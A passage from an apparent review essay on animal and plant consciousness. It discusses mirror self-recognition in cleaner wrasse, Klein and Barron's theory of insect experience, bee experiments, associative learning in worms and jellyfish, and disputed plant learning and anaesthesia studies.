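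Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours. Most of them attacked the reflection, then avoided it, then approached and watched it while moving about, and only then scraped. The researchers argue that slow learning cannot explain this, and that the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw the mirror. On the third and fourth days, three of the fish carried pieces of shrimp upwards, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, apparently watching the reflected shrimp sink.

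The speed is good evidence against gradual training, but it may also count against self-recognition. Gallup's inexperienced chimpanzees ignored their marks, and he took this as a sign that the others had learned to recognise themselves. In the 2022 study, five of nine inexperienced wrasse scraped their throats. Kohda and colleagues admitted that sceptics could use this result against them, since a fish that responds so soon may simply be reacting to the sight of a parasite. They also pointed out that Gallup had tested only two inexperienced chimpanzees, for half an hour. Sogawa's group observed that the fish scraped after they had finished examining the reflection, which favours recognition because a fish merely reacting to a parasite would have no reason to wait.

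These objections are weaker than they were in 2019. The wrasse probably connects the reflection with its own body. However, all these experiments come from Kohda's laboratory, and Gallup has asked for other laboratories to repeat them.

### A threshold or a gradient?

Gallup accepts the evidence only for humans, chimpanzees and orangutans. In his view, an animal either can or cannot become the object of its own attention, and almost all species cannot. He was less strict in 1977, when he allowed that animals might have different degrees of self-awareness and that the mirror test might detect only the highest degree.

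De Waal calls the all-or-nothing view a "Big Bang" theory and thinks it fits poorly with evolution, which usually builds complex abilities in small steps. He argues that every animal needs some kind of self-concept. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will carry its weight. Reactions to mirrors also vary by degrees. A robin may repeatedly attack its reflection in a window, while cats and dogs soon ignore theirs. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflections than with unfamiliar monkeys. De Waal put the wrasse at about the level of monkeys, below apes, but he wrote this before the photograph experiments.

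Capuchins do not fit easily into Gallup's account, because they neither recognise themselves in a mirror nor treat the reflection as a stranger. The wrasse is hard to fit into either man's account. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, find that neither brain size nor way of life gives a good reason for a small-brained fish to rank above most mammals. They suggest that self-awareness was already present in the common ancestor of fish and mammals, and that many species that fail the test are self-aware.

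They argue in part that an animal must recognise itself before it can use a mirror as a tool, as pigs and many monkeys reportedly do to find hidden food. They concede that marmosets are a problem for this argument. Marmosets can find food with a mirror, but those with a spot of chocolate cream put on their heads by experimenters tried to eat it off the reflection. One species of fish is also a narrow basis for a claim about all vertebrates.

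### Roosters that keep quiet

Chickens are among the species that fail the mark test. Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, looked for a natural behavior that depends on whether a rooster has company. Roosters call out a warning when they see a bird of prey, but usually only if another chicken is there to hear it.

According to *Conscious birds* (2025), experimenters put roosters in an arena divided by either a transparent panel or a mirror, and moved the shadow of a bird of prey across the ceiling. The roosters gave warnings when they could see another rooster through the panel, and kept silent when they were alone. They did not warn their reflection, even when another rooster was hidden behind the mirror.

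The roosters therefore did not treat the reflection as a companion. This does not show that they recognised themselves, because a rooster might ignore any bird that makes no sound of its own and copies every movement. Chickens can also mistake a reflection for another bird. *Domestic chickens solving mirror-mediated spatial location tasks uncovering their cognitive abilities* (2024) reports that nine hens threatened or attacked their reflections when they first saw them. But the rooster experiment, like the brown mark used with the wrasse, revealed behaviour that another test had missed. The mark test had not shown that roosters respond differently to a reflection and a real bird.

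### Bodies, thoughts and experiences

Passing the mark test is good evidence that an animal has a fairly rich bodily self-model, one that links how its body looks with where its parts are, but weak evidence that it has a reflective self-model. Children recognise themselves in a mirror long before they pass tests of understanding other people's beliefs, and Kohda and colleagues note that some brain damage prevents adults from recognising their reflections without affecting their understanding of other minds. One ability can therefore exist without the other, although Gallup expects them to go together.

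Failure is harder to interpret, because passing requires an animal to see well, be willing to look at its reflection and care about the mark. Dogs rely more on smell. In one experiment they sniffed their own urine with an added odour for longer than they sniffed either smell alone, which may be the closest equivalent of a mark test for dogs. Gorillas tend to avoid looking at one another's faces, and most of them fail, but Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. Even chimpanzees soon lose interest in a spot of dye. Lack of interest does not explain every failure, though. Gallup and colleagues report that animals that ignore marks on their faces will still touch marks on their wrists or bellies, which they can see directly. Failure also does not count against a simpler bodily self-model, since an animal could know the position of every limb without knowing what its face looks like.

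Neither result settles whether an animal has experiences. Most children cannot pass the test until they are 18 months to two years old, and some people with Alzheimer's disease stop recognising themselves in mirrors, but both groups can obviously still be in pain. Gallup distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, and he used the mirror to look for that awareness. A wrasse that scrapes its throat has probably connected the fish in the mirror with its own body, but it may or may not find the sight of the mark unpleasant.

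## Bees and roundworms: a model of the moving body

Some researchers think that a simple bodily self-model is enough for experience. The model only has to track where the animal is, how it is moving and what it needs. It need not include what the animal looks like, as the mirror test requires, or represent the animal's attention or thoughts. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron have argued for this position in most detail, and they conclude that bees have experience and roundworms don't.

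### Telling one's own movement from the world's

When a woman looks from one side of a room to the other, the image of the room sweeps across her retinas, but the room seems to stay still. If she gently presses the side of one eye with a finger, the image also moves, but the room seems to jump. Her brain can predict how an image will shift when it commands the eye muscles to move, but it makes no such prediction when a finger moves the eye.

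Every moving animal has to distinguish the sensations it causes from those the world causes. In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt studied how hoverflies do this. When a striped drum turns around a fly, the fly turns with the stripes. When the fly turns on its own, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, yet it does not turn back. To test whether a fly ignores its eyes while turning, the researchers twisted one fly's head upside down and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which images moved across its eyes. The fly spun in circles instead of walking normally, so it was still responding to what it saw as it turned.

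They concluded that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, which researchers now call an efference copy, and uses it to predict the resulting sensation. The motion that the animal attributes to the world is then

*w* = *s* − *p*

where *s* is the motion its eyes detect and *p* is the motion it predicts from its own command. Suppose a fly turns 10 degrees to the right. The image shifts 10 degrees to the left, as predicted, so *w* is zero. With the head upside down, the image shifts 10 degrees to the right instead. Counting rightward motion as positive, *w* = 10 − (−10) = 20. The world seems to have moved to the right, so the fly turns right to follow it, and this makes the error worse.

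An efference copy is about the least that could count as a bodily self-model. It carries information about what the animal is doing, but it may serve only one sense. Klein and Barron require much more.

### From the midbrain to the insect brain

Klein and Barron (2016) begin *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* with the human brain. They argue that the capacity to have any experience depends on the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and the structures around it, while the cortex largely determines what people experience. Besides the children Merker described, they cite evidence that many anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, but they find no part of it whose loss reliably ends all experience.

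They adopt Merker's account, in which these structures build a single model of the animal in its surroundings, and add that the model corrects all the senses for the body's movement. One shared correction is more efficient than a separate one for each sense. It is also more accurate, because each sense carries different information about how the body is moving. Hunger, thirst and past experience then determine how much each object in the model matters, and possible actions compete for control. Klein and Barron find the same functions in insects.

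| Function | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body | Optic tectum | Central complex |
| Registering needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Learning what matters | Basal ganglia and parts of the midbrain | Mushroom bodies |
| Choosing an action | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

Their original article, *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), claims that representing the world from the animal's perspective in this way is sufficient for experience. An insect with this model would have experiences even if it had no thoughts about them and no concept of itself.

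Merker had left insects out because older research suggested that their limb movements were controlled locally, with little direction from the brain. Klein and Barron reply that small lesions near the central complex can stop an insect from moving voluntarily. The jewel wasp exploits this when it stings a cockroach in the brain. The cockroach can still walk but rarely starts to, and the wasp leads it to a burrow by one antenna.

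A honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons and a human's has 86 billion. Klein and Barron think that how neurons are organised matters more than how many there are. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, is larger than a whole bee brain, but bees do a comparable job with a few widely branching cells.

### Can the midbrain feel?

The neuroscientist Brian Key rejects the first step of the argument. In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), he denies that the midbrain produces experience, so on his view, finding similar functions in an insect would be no evidence of what it feels. He thinks experience requires one network of neurons to monitor another and represent what it is doing, and also requires the brain to condense sensory information into summaries that fit into working memory.

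Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, answer that insects' centres for smell and vision already make such summaries and receive signals back from higher parts of the brain. They doubt this would satisfy Key, and they think his monitoring network comes close to putting a smaller brain inside the brain to watch it. Like Rosenthal's similar requirement, Key's needs a reason to believe that a pain does not hurt unless something in the brain represents it.

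They also disagree with the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson about what happens as people wake from anaesthesia. He objected that a brain-imaging study they had cited found some cortical activity to be necessary. They replied by quoting the full sentence, which says that "only minimal cortical activity is necessary". The correction is fair, but the study still found some cortical activity necessary, so it does not show that a human midbrain can support experience by itself. Mallatt and Todd Feinberg mostly support the case for insects but think it depends on disputed claims of Merker's. They suggest that the cortex took over functions that older structures once performed. If so, human experience could depend on the cortex even if a fish's or an insect's does not.

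Allen-Hermanson has also suggested that bees might be "natural zombies", which perform all these functions without feeling anything. Klein and Barron suspect that such doubts rest on Morgan's Canon, an 1894 rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. They point out that the rule counts against them only if experience is a higher process, and they believe experience is ancient and widespread. That is a good reply to the rule, but an ancient and widespread mechanism could still work without experience.

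*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* objects more specifically to a similar theory by Feinberg and Mallatt. Maps from several kinds of touch converge in the spinal cord of mammals, yet few people think the spinal cord feels anything. Klein and Barron can answer that the spinal cord does not combine its maps with the needs of the whole animal. The article also cites the fish midbrain as a structure that has maps but does not feel, an example that anyone who thinks fish feel will reject.

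### A view from here

Klein and Barron now rely less on Merker's anatomy. Their *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) starts with the decisions a foraging bee has to make. She needs nectar and pollen, must avoid predators, and has to save enough energy to get home. For each possible action, her brain has to estimate a separate value for each need.

A weighted sum of these values is often inadequate. Suppose one trip would bring back 10 units of nectar and no pollen, a second 10 units of pollen and no nectar, and a third 5 units of each. A colony short of both does best with the third. But if *a* and *b* are the weights for nectar and pollen, the trips score 10*a*, 10*b* and 5*a* + 5*b*. The third score is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. The bee needs a more flexible way to compare her options. Klein and Barron argue that her brain must first convert what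 she sees, needs and remembers into a common framework, and they call the mechanism that does this a phenomenal interface.

The framework represents the world from the bee's position, but it need not represent the bee as a self. It is closer to a view through a window, which already has a viewpoint, than to a street map on which a walker has to find herself. One could question whether something so slight should be called a self-model, although it does contain information about the bee's own movement and needs, which she uses to steer.

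Klein and Barron acknowledge assuming that certain structures are sufficient for experience, and then try to describe what those structures do. They count it in their favour that the result resembles experience in having a point of view and making things attractive or unpleasant.

### Three experiments with bees

Behavioural experiments could strengthen the case if bees did things that are hard to explain without feelings. Many of these experiments come from Lars Chittka's laboratory in London. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep, and concludes that there is still no formal certainty about insect consciousness.

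In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues gave bumblebees small balls. According to Queen Mary University of London's *First ever study shows bumble bees play*, individual bees rolled them between 1 and 117 times, although this brought them no food or mates and cleared nothing out of their way. The researchers then let another 42 bees visit a yellow chamber and a blue one in turn, for 20 minutes at a time. Only one colour of chamber ever contained balls, and baffles at the entrance hid what was inside. When the bees later chose between the colours with no balls present, they preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained balls.

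Ball-rolling therefore seems to be rewarding in itself, in the sense the experiment measures, which is that it makes the bees return. They might return without feeling any pleasure, though many people would call this play and suppose that the bees enjoy it. Bees spend much of their lives handling flowers, and they may have inherited a tendency to practise on small objects.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bees put up with harmful heat for better food. They used 41 bees and four feeders. Two feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Different colours marked the two pairs. After the bees had fed at all four, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

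When all the feeders held equally sweet solution, the share of visits to the hot ones fell from half to about 30 per cent, so the bees disliked the heat. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed at the hot ones. Sweetness also affected their choices before any feeders were heated, but the effect was larger afterwards (*P* = 0.039). All the bees did the unheated trials first, so practice may have contributed to the increase. Practice does not explain why bees avoided hot feeders that were no sweeter than the cool ones.

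The bees also made fewer landings without feeding, down from about 2.5 in the first foraging trip to 1.1 in the last. They had evidently learned to choose by colour or position before they could taste the sugar or feel the heat. This rules out a simple reflex and shows that the brain weighs a remembered danger against a remembered benefit. Gibbons and colleagues call the result consistent with pain but not proof of it.

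In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, published in 2013, Clint Perry and Barron tested whether honeybees respond to their own uncertainty. Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices* describes an apparatus with two chambers, in which bees chose between visual targets according to a rule. They got sweet nectar for a correct choice and a bitter solution for a wrong one, but could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the choice was hard, which raised their success rate in the trials they completed. They also used the exit in a new task.

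A bee that leaves a hard trial seems to know that it does not know the answer, which would require some representation of its own mental state. In their reply to critics, Klein and Barron caution that bees could leave by default when two options attract them equally, so they need not represent their uncertainty. Perry answers in *What Bees Don't Know Can Help Them* that nobody knows which explanation is simpler for a brain, because even leaving by default requires the bee to tell hard trials from easy ones. The experiment therefore supports flexible decision-making but leaves open whether bees have even a basic reflective self-model.

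### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a marker of consciousness based on how an animal learns. Associative learning is common and can happen without awareness. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* (Ehret and Romand, 2022) reports that researchers can condition reflexes even in anaesthetised mammals. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore look for a much more open-ended kind of associative learning.

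An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn that a new combination, such as a blue square that smells of mint, predicts food, even though neither the blue square nor the mint predicts it alone. It can learn new sequences of actions and connect two events separated in time. It can also build on what it already knows. If a tone starts to come before the square, the animal learns to respond to the tone. If the square later predicts a shock, the animal starts to avoid it.

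Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal can learn in this way only if its brain binds features together, holds them in memory, attends selectively, assigns flexible values and distinguishes its own body from the world. They consider these abilities jointly sufficient for a minimal form of consciousness. The learning is a sign of these abilities, so an animal that fails the test might still be conscious. A bodily self-model is only one part of their account.

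There is some evidence from humans that the gap in time matters. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire tried to teach people to blink at a sound that predicted a puff of air to the eye. People learned to blink when the sound overlapped with the puff, even if they hadn't noticed the connection, but when the sound stopped before the puff came, only those who had noticed it learned. Even if people need awareness to learn across such a gap, other animals might not.

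Most vertebrates, many insects, some crustaceans, and octopuses and their relatives qualify under this marker. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* adds that the land snails *Helix* and *Limax* might qualify, because they can learn by building on earlier associations.

This list overlaps heavily with Klein and Barron's. *Gut consciousness* (2026) notes that the leading accounts use quite different criteria but all place the origin of experience in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these accounts all tie experience to fast movement, senses that work at a distance, and centralised brains.

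### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have fully mapped. It senses touch, temperature and chemicals, and can learn. Klein and Barron excluded it in 2016 because they thought it could not locate itself or anything else in space. A hungry worm moves faster but searches at random, whereas a hungry bee or ant returns to where it found food before.

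Later experiments weakened this contrast. In 2021 Eleni Gourgou and colleagues reported that worms could use touch and a sense of their bodies' position to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze contained food, and that they still chose that arm after the food was gone. A worm could do this without a map, by learning to turn one way, but even then its search would not be random.

Like the hoverfly, the worm has to separate stimulation it causes from stimulation that comes from outside, though its version of the problem is simpler. Worms give off carbon dioxide, so a worm that backs up can crawl into gas it has just released. Julia Riedl, Manuel Zimmer and colleagues found in 2022 that the neurons that start a reversal also release a chemical that makes a carbon dioxide sensor less active. When the researchers disabled this signal, the worms overreacted to the gas. If separating self-caused from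 external stimulation were enough for experience, *C. elegans* would have experience.

The roundworm even makes trade-offs. A hungry worm takes longer than a well-fed one to retreat from the unpleasant smell of octanol, and a circuit of two kinds of sensory neuron and three kinds of interneuron can account for this. Similarly simple circuits exist in the human spinal cord and retina, which do not feel anything by themselves. A trade-off is therefore weak evidence of feeling unless it involves something more, such as the learned colours in the bumblebee experiment.

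Klein and Barron still exclude the worm in 2025, but for a different reason. They think its drives, which run in parallel and inhibit one another, amount to a weighted sum rather than a common framework. The maze and carbon dioxide experiments do not contradict this argument. But it is harder to check because, as Klein and Barron acknowledge, nobody yet knows exactly how a phenomenal interface transforms its inputs, so nobody can yet show precisely what the worm lacks.

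Standard lists of markers do not settle the matter either. One common requirement is a brain region that integrates information from different senses. Some researchers think the worm's interneurons meet it. The insect biologist Meghan Barrett cites a 2022 analysis as evidence that they do not, and adds that this conclusion is unlikely to change because the worm's whole nervous system is already known.

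### A jellyfish that learns

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, which steers around underwater roots, by contrast has good eyes but no brain. Its 24 eyes sit on four sensory structures, each with about a thousand neurons. Klein and Barron excluded it because these subsystems are separate.

In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put these jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The grey stripes looked like distant roots, so the animals kept bumping into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were staying about 50 per cent further from it, hitting it half as often and making four times as many successful turns away from it. They had learned to associate faint stripes with collisions.

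The researchers then removed single sensory structures and exposed them to moving grey bars. The structures did not respond at first, but they began to send the commands for a turn after the researchers paired the bars with weak electric pulses that imitated the signals from a collision.

This refutes the view that associative learning requires a brain. It does not refute Klein and Barron, and it supports their description of the jellyfish, because one quarter of its visual system could learn in isolation. The result also does not meet Ginsburg and Jablonka's standard, since the jellyfish learned one connection that bears directly on how it normally swims. If the jellyfish has experiences, it is unclear whether there is one subject or four. Søvik and Perry (2016) exclude jellyfish because they hold that sentience requires a central nervous system, which only bilaterally symmetrical animals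 have.

### Assuming that all animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews, who helped organise the New York Declaration, thinks arguments over which animals are conscious are holding research back. In her 2024 article "All Animals Are Conscious", she proposes that scientists assume every animal is conscious, including worms and jellyfish, and ask what kinds of consciousness each has.

Researchers chose their markers by starting with humans and looking for similar features elsewhere. They would need a well-supported theory of consciousness to know which features matter, and they need evidence from many kinds of animal to build one. If they consider only animals with human-like markers, they may never get that evidence. Andrews suggests that simple animals could be especially useful, much as worms and flies have been in genetics.

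The proposal is a policy for research, so its assumption does not have to be proved true. A better objection is that no result could make researchers give up the assumption, because they would interpret every finding as evidence about what form an animal's consciousness takes. The assumption also covers sponges, which have no neurons, and it is not obvious why someone who includes sponges should stop at animals. Andrews's reason for distrusting human-like markers applies to plants and fungi as well.

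Others would put the burden of proof on the other side. Key had earlier compared belief in fish pain to belief in Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the sun, which nobody can disprove. Klein and Barron agree with Andrews that lists of markers are not enough, but they want a theory that explains how small brains could produce experience. Their own theory excludes some animals.

The worm's trade-off circuit suggests how the assumption could be useful even to a sceptic. Researchers who suppose that the worm feels hunger and disgust will look for the neurons responsible, and finding such a simple circuit gives them a reason to stop treating these trade-offs as a sign of feeling. But they could have learned this without believing that the worm is conscious.

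### Orders of self

In *Why is anything conscious?* (2024, revised March 2026), Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica explain mathematically how self-models arise, and they rank organisms by how many layers their self-models have. They start from the premise that living bodies are attracted to some states and repelled by others, because bodies without these attractions and repulsions soon die. They argue that organisms learn to recognise objects only as causes of these good and bad states, so an animal would respond to ripe fruit as something good before it could represent red as a neutral property.

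In their formalism, the environment is a set of possible states, and a body can distinguish only a limited number of conditions in it. A policy π is a combination of such conditions that constrains what the organism does. Its extension *E*(π) contains every more specific description that is compatible with it. Their measure of how little a policy commits the organism to is

*w*(π) = |*E*(π)|

which is the number of descriptions in the extension. Among the policies that have worked so far, they say, the best learner chooses the one with the highest *w*. Suppose a fly has escaped two growing shadows, both in the morning. "Flee growing shadows" and "flee growing shadows in the morning" both fit its experience, but the first has the higher *w*, and it also works in the afternoon.

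A "causal identity" for *b* is a policy that an organism *a* uses to distinguish events caused by *b* from similar events with other causes. If *b* is *a* itself, the organism has a first-order self and can tell what it caused from what it didn't, as the hoverfly does. A second-order self includes *a*'s prediction of how *b* sees *a*. A mouse that stays still because it expects the cat to notice movement would need one. A third-order self adds another layer of these predictions. Bennett and colleagues prove that the best learners acquire these selves if their bodies can represent enough distinctions and if doing so benefits them, as when predators become more sophisticated.

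They hold that a first-order self is necessary and sufficient for experience. Access consciousness, which they connect with communicating meaning, also requires a second-order self. They therefore expect experience without access to be common among animals, and they consider access without experience implausible. An earlier version of the paper classed nematodes as creatures that learn but lack a first-order self. Its examples were the housefly for a first-order self, the cat for a second-order self and the human for a third-order self.

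The formalism helps to explain why self-models would evolve in some animals and not others. It also gives "more self-awareness" a clearer meaning, in terms of how many predictions are nested inside one another. It is less useful for borderline cases such as the worm, whose carbon dioxide filter already distinguishes one kind of event when the worm causes it from the same event with another cause. Whether this counts as a first-order self depends on how general the policy has to be.

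The connection to feeling is the weakest part of the argument. Bennett and colleagues call attraction and repulsion "qualitative", and conclude that an organism could not process information in this way without experience. But their theorems are about which policies a good learner adopts, so someone could accept every theorem and still deny that a fly with a first-order self must feel anything when it is drawn towards sugar.

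## Plants: learning, electrical signals and anaesthesia

Like worms and flies, plants move towards what helps them and away from what harms them, but they do so mostly by growing, and they have no nerve cells. Many biologists think this rules out experience. A small group of botanists and philosophers disagree, citing experiments in which plants seem to learn, weigh options and lose their responses under anaesthetic.

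### From Darwin to plant neurobiology

The argument is much older than these experiments. Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, quotes the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who wrote in 1793 that nobody could settle whether plants feel. In 1848 the psychologist Gustav Fechner suggested that plant fibres might carry sensations as well as nerves do. Fechner admitted that the evidence was weak, but defended the idea partly because he preferred it to a mindless natural world.

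In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis described how a root bends away from an object that presses on its tip. The bend forms further up, so the tip must send some influence to the cells above it. The Darwins wrote that the tip acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals", but noted that plants have no nerves. According to Pecere, Darwin was comparing behaviour and did not mean that plants are literally conscious.

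Scientists became wary of the subject after 1973, when the bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants* claimed that plants could read minds and enjoyed Beethoven. Research revived in the 2000s under the name "plant neurobiology". The experiments on learning are newer, but Pecere finds that both sides still use nineteenth-century arguments: supporters appeal to the continuity of life, and critics warn against reading human feelings into plants.

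### The plant that stopped folding its leaves

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds of being touched or shaken. Folding probably protects the plant from grazing animals, but it also cuts photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent, so a plant that folds at every harmless jolt gets less energy. In 1873, the German botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer studied how the response fades with repetition. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) describes how twentieth-century psychologists tested the plant with methods designed for animals.

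In the best-known experiment, the ecologist Monica Gagliano, with Renton and other colleagues, put potted plants on a vertical rail and let them fall 15 centimetres onto foam (*Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, 2014). The fall made every leaf fold but did no damage. In one day, 56 plants each went through seven series of 60 drops. Their leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of the day the leaves no longer closed. Plants kept in dim light, where losing photosynthesis does more harm, stopped folding sooner than plants in brighter light.

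Exhausted plants would also stop folding, so the researchers shook the trained plants for five seconds, and the leaves closed. Ten minutes later the same plants ignored another series of drops. After six days, the plants in dim light still kept their leaves open, while those in bright light had lost some of the effect. But the researchers measured the leaves only at the end of each series, so they could not rule out that the plants had quickly habituated again. In a longer test, they moved plants from dim to bright light or the reverse and left them alone for 28 days. The trained plants still kept their leaves open when dropped. This test used only 26 plants, including controls, and the article gives the number of controls as ten in one place and twelve in another.

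The psychologist Robert Biegler objected in 2017 that the plants might have been tired after all. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) answered in *Plants learn and remember* that tired plants could not have folded when shaken, and asked critics for new data. Their answer addresses complete exhaustion, but it is less effective against the possibility that the plants had become less sensitive and that shaking was the stronger jolt. Gagliano's team say that untrained plants fold as readily when dropped as when shaken. Running the experiment in reverse, by shaking plants until they stopped responding and then dropping them, would help. Tiredness is in any case a poor explanation for an effect that lasts a month.

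*Mimosa* probably habituates, but this is weak evidence of experience. Habituation requires only that a sensor's signal has less and less effect on a response, and a simple reflex circuit can do that.

### Peas, fans and blue light

Associative learning would be more impressive, because the plant would have to connect two events. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment based on Pavlov's, in which dogs learned to salivate at a sound that predicted food. Pea seedlings grow towards blue light, but a gentle breeze does not normally affect their direction.

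Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue lamp came on for an hour. The fan and the lamp were always on the same arm for some seedlings and always on opposite arms for others. The researchers kept changing which arm had the lamp, so only the fan predicted where the light would be.

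By the fourth day the seedlings had reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed, and all 19 grew into the arm where they had last received light. Another 26 received only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the other arm. Of the 13 trained with fan and lamp together, 8 grew into the predicted arm, as did 9 of the 13 trained with them apart. In a second experiment, seedlings trained during their daytime showed a similar effect, but those trained at other times did not.

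These results depend heavily on the perfect score of the undisturbed seedlings. If the other 26 had grown at random, 17 or more would have entered the predicted arm in about 8 per cent of such experiments. The fan might therefore have disrupted the seedlings' response to the light without teaching them anything.

The plant biologist Kasey Markel called this possibility "fan-induced amnesia" and added controls to test for it. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with 203 seedlings in the four main groups, compared with 73 in the original, and had them scored by someone who did not know how each had been trained. The fan made no significant difference in either version of the training. Unlike Gagliano's, the undisturbed seedlings grew towards the last light only slightly more often than expected by chance.

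This second finding became the main subject of the dispute. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues argued that Markel's experiment could not have detected learning because the peas did not reliably grow towards the lamp. Similarly, a dog that does not salivate at food will not learn to salivate at a bell. Gagliano's team suspected that light had leaked between Markel's tubes, which stood close together in a small cabinet. Their own tubes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

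Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that the weak response to light had made learning harder to detect, and that the closer spacing had let in more background light. But each seedling still received most of its light from its own lamp. Markel was more surprised by the original result. Most experiments on growth towards light use several hours of light from one side, and seedlings of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, have barely begun to bend after one. Gagliano's peas had received one hour of light, after earlier sessions on the opposite side, yet every undisturbed seedling had grown towards it.

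Markel's experiment leaves the only striking report of associative learning in plants without independent support, though it does not show that peas cannot learn. According to Pecere, Ponkshe and colleagues have since tried to repeat the experiment, and they suggest improvements to the method. A study of wild strawberries trained to find nutrients in light or in shade gave mixed results, some of them the opposite of those predicted.

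### Plants under anaesthetic

In the 1870s the physiologist Claude Bernard used ether to stop *Mimosa* from folding its leaves. In 2018 Ken Yokawa, František Baluška and colleagues found that anaesthetics stopped *Mimosa* leaves, pea tendrils and Venus flytraps from moving, and that movement returned when they removed the anaesthetic. A flytrap normally snaps shut when an insect touches the sensitive hairs inside it. Each touch sets off an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that spreads across the trap. Under ether, these pulses disappeared.

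The idea that ether made the flytrap lose consciousness, as it does people, assumes that the plant was conscious to begin with. Ether affects the membranes and ion channels of many kinds of cell. Yokawa's team found that anaesthetics also slowed the germination of cress seeds and the build-up of chlorophyll in seedlings, though nobody treats this as evidence that making chlorophyll is a conscious activity.

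In 2022 Sönke Scherzer and colleagues found that touching a hair on a flytrap under ether still produced a calcium signal at the hair's base, but the signal did not spread to the rest of the trap. The blocked signal is enough to explain why the trap stays open.

Even in mammals, loss of movement is a poor guide to loss of experience. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues disconnected the forebrains of rats and found that the dose of anaesthetic needed to stop them moving away from a harmful stimulus stayed about the same. Anaesthetics stop such movements mainly by acting on the spinal cord. Conversely, some surgical patients given muscle relaxants wake up during an operation but cannot move.

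Pecere compares the plant experiments with research on pain in fish. But in some of the best-known fish experiments, researchers gave painkillers to injured fish, which then rubbed their wounds less and behaved more normally, suggesting that something had been troubling them. Ether only stops a plant from responding and does not return an injured plant to normal behaviour.

### Choosing where to grow

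Much of the positive case for taking plant consciousness seriously comes from Paco Calvo, Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Anthony Trewavas, and it includes decision-making as well as learning. In *Decision Making in Plants*, Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) say that an organism makes a decision when it selects between courses of action by evaluating them in the light of information. Dodder, a parasitic plant, grows towards tomato if it has a choice between tomato and wheat, but grows towards wheat if there is nothing else. Velvetleaf roots spread out evenly when the plant is alone, but when it has a neighbour, where they grow depends on both the neighbour's position and the distribution of nutrients.

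In one experiment, researchers split each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, constant in one pot and fluctuating in the other. When the average was too low, the plants grew more roots in the fluctuating pot, which looks almost like gambling. When it was high enough, they grew more in the constant pot. This makes sense for survival because if a plant needs five units and the constant pot supplies three, only the fluctuating pot can ever supply enough.

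Lee and colleagues argue that researchers who say that bacteria make decisions should say the same of plants, since neither has a central controller. They do not claim that such decisions are conscious. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo go further elsewhere, suggesting that conscious experience might help plants behave flexibly, but they present this as a question for research. The bumblebees relied on learned cues when they put up with heat for better sugar, but nobody has shown that the peas did so.

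Trewavas goes furthest, concluding in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021) that plants can be described as conscious. He suggests keeping "consciousness" for humans and using "awareness" for all other organisms. But his "awareness" means the same as the broad definition of consciousness, so his conclusion shows nothing about whether plants experience anything.

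In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas (2024) replies to Sharon Kingsland and Lincoln Taiz, who had accused supporters of plant intelligence of distorting what famous scientists wrote. He defines intelligence as behaviour that adapts during an individual's life, and cites a review with fifteen published examples of plant memory. In many of them, an earlier stress prepared a plant for a later one. He also argues that a sentence he had attributed to Darwin fairly summarises Darwin's opinion, and says it does not matter to him whether Darwin wrote those words. The evidence of memory is relevant to intelligence as he defines it, but it does not answer the separate objections to plant consciousness.

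### Integrated information in a growing tip

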